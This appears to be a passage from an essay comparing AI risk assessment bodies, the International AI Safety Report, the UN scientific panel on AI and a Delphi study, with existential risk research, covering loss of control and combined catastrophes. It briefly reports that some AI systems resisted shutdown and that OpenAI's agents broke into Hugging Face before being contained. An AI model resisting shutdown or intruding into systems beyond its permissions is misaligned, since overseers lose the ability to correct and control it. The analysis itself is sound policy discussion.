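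Several people with links to existential risk studies also contributed. The writers included Kasirzadeh; Davidson and Hadshar, who are both now at Forethought; and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI. Sandberg, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Dafoe and Garfinkel were informal reviewers. No writer gave CSER as an affiliation. The list of contributors doesn't show who wrote which section, so it is hard to know what these people added. However, the section on loss of control cites Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes, and an article by Ó hÉigeartaigh on what could cause human extinction. The section also traces the worry about loss of control to Turing, Good and Wiener, much as the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion traced that idea to Good and Turing.

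### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations, and told it to publish an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, according to New Kerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts*. The panel can't make or enforce rules and, according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, will not prescribe policy.

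The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented it at a United Nations briefing a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. According to Rudaw, the panel found that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, and warned that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would stay under human control. *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), a Reuters story in Business Standard, describes a similar warning about catastrophic harm.

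Forty people can easily agree that there is no guarantee against a catastrophe, because that is true whether the risk is one in a million or one in two. Governments can learn from such a warning that scientists can't rule out a catastrophe, but it doesn't help them decide how much to spend on preventing one.

### Panels compared with a dedicated field

The Safety Report and the UN panel have a better claim to speak for the public than FHI had, because governments nominate the report's advisers and vote on the panel's members. This partly answers Cremer and Kemp's complaint that a small, unrepresentative group was deciding which risks everyone should take. Government involvement gives both bodies a mandate to assess AI risk, but it doesn't make their assessments correct. The Delphi study had no such mandate, and 79% of its experts came from Europe or North America.

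Panels can also study each subject in more depth. In their section on jobs, for example, Bengio and colleagues report that national studies in Denmark and the United States found no overall effect on employment, while other research found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Few existential risk researchers could assess that evidence as well as labour economists can. A panel with many reviewers is also more likely to catch mistakes like the flaw Kent found in Tegmark and Bostrom's argument about colliders.

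Careful review by a panel takes time, however, while a single researcher can revise an estimate in an afternoon. The Safety Report, published in February 2026, judged that AI systems did not consistently show the capabilities needed for a loss of control outside the laboratory. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI contained them, so the judgement that present systems could not permanently escape control may still be right, but an official relying on the report in August would have missed the most relevant evidence.

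The panels are less independent than they look. Bengio leads the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and co-wrote the September paper on an intelligence explosion. Six of the Safety Report's writers, including two of its three chapter leads, also co-wrote the Delphi study. Similar warnings from these groups are therefore weaker evidence than the same warnings would be from people who had never worked together. The same is true of similar warnings from existential risk researchers.

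Dividing the work also leaves gaps. Bengio and colleagues devote eight sections to particular risks, but none is mainly about how those risks combine. The section on loss of control refers to those on cyberattacks and competition but excludes cases in which people gradually hand over important decisions to AI. The section on human autonomy covers such cases only in part. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, in which fraud and propaganda leave a society too weak to recover from an attack on its power grid, would be spread across several sections. Even a very good section on each risk would not show how likely the whole sequence was.

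The panel imagined in the pooled-panel test would have tried to work out the combined risk, because its members explain their findings to each other and do the arithmetic. The experts in the Delphi study exchanged reasons about individual risks but never estimated the total, and the Safety Report described the conditions for a loss of control but not how likely they were to occur together. An existential risk researcher who tries to combine these findings is doing work that the real panels did not do. That doesn't make the researcher's answer reliable, and a panel could do the same work by adding a chapter on how the risks interact and asking its members for an overall estimate.
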